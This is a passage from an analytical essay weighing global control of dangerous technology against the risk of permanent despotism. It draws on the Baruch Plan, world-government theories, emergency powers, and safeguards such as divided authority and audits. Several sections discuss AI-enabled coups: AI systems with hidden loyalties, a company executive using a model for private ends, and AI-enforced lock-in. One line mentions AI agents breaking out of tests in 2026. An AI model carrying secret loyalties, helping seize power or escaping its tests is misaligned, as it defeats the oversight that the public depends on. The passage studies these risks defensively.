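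| Verified limits on computing | Chip records, licences and perhaps an off switch | AI work below the ceiling | Shutting down rivals and exempting friends |
| International monopoly | The dangerous plants or AI models | All other work | Seizing what they operate |
| World government with preventive policing | Armed force and constant surveillance | Local administration | Permanent despotism |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

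Governments have seriously negotiated over an international monopoly once. In early 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a group of State Department advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer considered how to control them. Their proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because a national uranium plant could supply either power stations or bombs and inspectors would have to guess which the government intended.

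The advisers wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any state that opened its own mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons, so violations would be much easier to recognise. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

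The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons before the controls were in place, and that they keep the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, which never came. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

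The order of steps was an obstacle. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm before it had any reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. A fairer timetable might not have helped, though, because each side would still have been giving up something it already had or expected to have soon. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the US Senate might well have refused to let an international body run American uranium plants.

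### The case for a unified world

The historian Michael Bess argues that climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI all need global solutions. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, go further and argue that several theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance". Such a system greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes through an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. If they are right, the time of perils may end.

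Such a system would reduce the risk of extinction in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely. It would end the arms races in which governments neglect safety, as the Soviet Union did with a biological weapons programme that accidentally released anthrax in 1979. And it would help with problems that no country can solve alone, such as sharing vaccines in a pandemic. Thorstad doubts that uniting humanity would reduce the risk enough. Jebari and Adler cite these effects in reply, arguing that unity would remove the rivalry that makes governments take risks, as well as widen the population a government cares about. This is a good reply, but they do not estimate how far the risk would fall.

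Their prediction draws on three schools of thought:

- Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made independent states too dangerous. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire.
- The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and states also struggle for recognition as equals. In his view, only a world state can guarantee it, and one will probably emerge within about 200 years.
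- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to tie states together until war between them is practically impossible.

Other realists, including John Mearsheimer, disagree. He argues that states will not submit to institutions that serve their rivals, and that oceans prevent any one power from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle, but this addresses only his second point. They also note that trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. But it had already reached about 61% in 2008, so the trend they extrapolate had nearly stopped. The recent record of nuclear treaties doesn't suggest steady progress towards unity either.

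Even if Wendt is right, unity may come too late. With a constant 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for 200 years is about 37%.

The argument also gives little support to the strongest form of central control. Jebari and Adler's definition covers everything from a voluntary union of states to a world state with a monopoly of force. They treat these as much the same because they are concerned only with extinction. By that measure, a worldwide tyranny that kept humanity alive forever would be a success. They also think terrorist attacks are unlikely to threaten extinction, so their case is for restraining governments and does not require surveillance of private citizens.

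The political theorist Daniel Deudney, who has been classed as a realist, wants to restrain governments without creating a world state. Under his proposal, nobody could use weapons of mass destruction without the agreement of several separate authorities. States would depend on this arrangement for their security, but no single body would command the weapons.

### How a despotism could last

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that the people living under it can no longer change. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not achieve it. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years when it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died.

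The economist Bryan Caplan thinks future regimes could last much longer. In a post on Econlib (2005), he argues that "succession is the key to longevity", because a regime survives only if its next leaders believe in it. A totalitarian state with free neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours, so Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger. He considers the great technological danger to be anything that solves the problem of succession.

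Caplan later gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, as he recalls in Econlib (2008). He admits this involves guesswork. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers the danger serious but somewhat less pressing than its top priorities, because several unlikely things would have to happen. According to its overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then secure its position. A world government set up for safety would make the first step much easier, since a single takeover would be enough.

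Advanced AI might solve the succession problem. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. A regime could keep many digital copies of a detailed record of its founders' aims and use them to correct errors in any one copy. AI systems would carry out these aims and consult the record, or even a simulation of the founders, when something new came up. If one system's behaviour began to drift, the others could reset it. With enough power to defeat any rival, such a regime might last for millions of years.

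This argument assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue a given aim and that one regime or alliance becomes dominant. Neither condition holds today. A dictator could not have relied on the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026, for example. Better control over AI would prevent such accidents, but it would also bring the first condition closer.

Many features that make a defence last also make its mistakes last. If its risk of ending stayed constant, an institution with a 90% chance of surviving a century would last about 950 years on average. If nobody could amend its rules, a serious fault in them would last just as long. If the rules instead had a half-life of 19 years, like a typical constitution, the fault would last about 27 years on average. AI inspectors that never forgot how to find hidden uranium would keep that skill from being lost, but they could enforce an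 unjust rule just as consistently.

### How AI could help a small group take power

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence protects the public. A government that treats its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly risks being overthrown. Members of those forces can also refuse an order. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Automated forces could remove both protections, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

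In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three conditions that would help a small group to seize power:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials are openly loyal to one leader.
- Somebody secretly builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then rely on.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattack.

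These conditions could arise in a company as well as a government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent, for instance by shaping regulation in its favour.

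Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this. It would require AI far more capable than today's, or armed forces that had handed much of their work to machines. But the third condition raises a serious objection to an international monopoly on advanced AI. If an authority stopped everyone else from training powerful models while it ran its own, its directors would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Limits on computing that applied to everyone, including the authority, would avoid this problem.

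### Emergency powers that stay

Control may also grow through ordinary politics, without a coup, because almost any measure can seem justified if the danger is human extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that governments often use fear to justify emergency powers and then keep them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the legal basis for much wider surveillance.

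Nuclear weapons have already concentrated power within the United States. Because an attack might leave only minutes to respond, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy". The threat also led to far greater military secrecy, though Cremer and Kemp doubt this secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

Cremer and Kemp call the habit of answering a crisis by reasserting authority the "Stomp Reflex", and think it can make disasters worse. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This is suggestive, but badly governed countries may use more emergency powers and also lose more lives for other reasons. Their stronger objection is to Bostrom's surveillance system. The armed forces, technology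 companies and powerful states most able to create catastrophic weapons would often run it, so it might leave the most dangerous people unwatched.

Cremer and Kemp would rather ban some dangerous technologies outright and have assemblies of ordinary citizens consider any policy meant to reduce catastrophic risk. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. Their claim that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons is weaker, because Sagan and Valentino found support for a nuclear strike. A ban also needs inspectors and penalties, so democratic approval cannot fully replace central control. But citizens who would live under that control have good reason to ask whether a milder measure would be enough.

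### Weighing despotism against catastrophe

Suppose an authority could cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%, but would add a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent despotism. It would remove 0.4 percentage points of one risk and add 0.5 points of the other, so it would be worth having only if the despotism were less than 80% as bad as a catastrophe.

Over a century, the chance that a catastrophe comes first would fall from 39% to about 8%, but the chance that despotism comes first would be 38%. The chance of avoiding both would fall from 61% to 55%.

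Whether D is below 0.8 depends on the kind of catastrophe. Humanity could recover from most nuclear wars but not from permanent despotism, so D could easily be above 1 for such a war. For extinction, D might be well below 0.8, since people would still be alive under despotism and many might find their lives worth living. A measure justified against an engineered disease that could kill everyone might therefore be too dangerous as a defence against nuclear war.

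The result is also very sensitive to the added risk of despotism.

| Yearly risk of despotism that control adds | Control is worth having if D is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.4 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year, a hundredth of the figure in the example. But he did not assume that anyone would set up a world authority, and he counted only regimes that last a thousand years. The reduction in catastrophic risk is just as uncertain. If that risk starts at the nuclear experts' 0.24% a year, cutting it by four-fifths would remove only 0.19 percentage points. With an added risk of 0.5% a year, D would then have to be below about 0.4.

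A safeguard against despotism may be worth adopting even if it weakens protection against catastrophe. Suppose a narrower authority would cut the risk of catastrophe only to 0.2% but add just a 0.1% risk of despotism. It would be preferable to the stronger authority whenever D is above 0.25.

### How far one generation may bind the next

A defence that lasts a century will bind people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson thought it was wrong for one generation to bind another. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must not ruin it. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He thought a right to repeal old laws was not enough, because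 factions and corrupt representatives could prevent a majority from using it.

Madison replied in February 1790 that regular expiry would leave a dangerous gap whenever people failed to agree on a replacement, and that a constitution that kept ending would never earn the respect that helps it survive. He also expected property to lose value as each expiry date approached. He argued that a generation can owe something for what it inherits. If people borrow money to repel an invasion, their descendants benefit and may fairly help to repay the debt.

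Madison was right about the practical danger, which is greater for a protection that must never lapse. His debt argument also applies well to defence, because people benefit when their grandparents prevent a war. But it does not justify every burden, since descendants may owe something for protection that works but hardly for a surveillance system that was never needed. Jefferson's word "usufruct" supports some obligation too, since people who must not ruin the earth have a duty to guard against destroying it.

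In *The obligation to long-term governance*, the philosophers Düvel and Schmidt (2026) look for a position between the two. They start from the claim that future people will have basic rights that matter to decisions now. If only sustained state action can protect those rights, a liberal democracy has a duty to take it, provided it is feasible and proportionate. Economic losses do not usually justify refusing.

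Generational sovereignty, meaning each generation's right to govern itself, counts against measures that are hard to change. Düvel and Schmidt accept this but deny that it always outweighs the basic rights of people who will live later. They compare such measures to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The former Soviet republics that joined the European Union likewise made it harder for later governments to undo their legal and market reforms.

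The comparison with Ulysses is imperfect, because he had only himself tied up and his crew released him once the danger had passed. The European case is closer, but members can leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020. Both arrangements are therefore less permanent than a world authority might be.

Düvel and Schmidt's test of proportionality is more useful. A measure fails it if a milder one would protect the same rights. They do not apply the test to weapons, but a permanent ban on making weapons-grade uranium would probably pass, since it would protect later generations' lives while restricting their freedom only a little. Constant surveillance of everybody would be much harder to justify, because it would restrict the basic rights of the people it was meant to protect. The test gives no exact answer when both sides have a strong claim, but it puts the burden of justification on whoever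 wants a rule that later generations cannot repeal.

### Safeguards and their cost in protection

| Safeguard | How it limits abuse | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Controllers have fewer powers to misuse | Weaker against threats outside the mandate |
| Divided authority | One corrupt body cannot act alone | Weaker if every body has a veto |
| Expiry unless renewed | Powers end if nobody can justify them | Much weaker if basic protections can expire |
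| Outside audit | Exposes abuse and useless powers | Little loss, and often a gain |
| Right of exit | Members can escape a corrupt authority | Much weaker |

A narrow mandate might let an authority count chips and uranium but not read private messages. But the authority may then miss a danger its founders did not foresee. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the Additional Protocol gave them wider access to look for the same material, but no power over unrelated parts of life. Founders can strictly limit what inspectors look for and still let them go wherever the evidence leads.

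Dividing authority can reduce abuse with little loss of protection, depending on the voting rule. Suppose any one body has a 5% chance of falling under the control of people who would misuse it, and a 5% chance of failing to act against a real threat. With three such bodies that fail independently, the results are as follows:

| Rule for taking action | Chance of misuse | Chance of failing to act |
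|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 5% | 5% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring unanimity suits decisions where acting wrongly would be worse than failing to act, such as launching a nuclear weapon, and Deudney's proposal works this way. It suits inspections badly, because any one body could block them to shield a violator, as a permanent member of the Security Council can with its veto. The two-out-of-three rule protects against both wrongful action and the shielding of violators better than a single body deciding alone. But if all three bodies relied on the same AI model and somebody had built a secret loyalty into it, they would fail together, so they would need different AI suppliers as well as different directors.

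Letting a basic protection expire is dangerous, as the end of New START showed. Expiry dates are safer for emergency powers, but they may not restrain those powers much. Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal than for the last would make such powers harder to extend. Routine counting of uranium or chips could continue by default.

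An outside audit can improve protection by finding powers that do not work. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, an independent oversight board examined the programme. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board published its findings only after a leak, so auditors need access from the beginning and the right to publish. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that controllers should not choose or pay their own auditors. If an authority relied on AI, its auditors would also have to test the AI systems for secret loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably.

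A right of exit weakens protection most, because the state that most wants a forbidden weapon has the best reason to leave, as North Korea showed. Wendt thinks a world state would be stable because it could stop its members from opting out, but that would also trap them if it became despotic. A compromise would require several years' notice, keep inspectors in place during that time, and make a departing state return any material or equipment received under the agreement. A determined government might still break these terms, but others would have more time to respond.

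People need a right of exit too. In 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which helped bring down their government within months. An authority that controlled only uranium or chips would leave such escapes possible because countries could still have different governments, but a world state would leave people no other country to go to.
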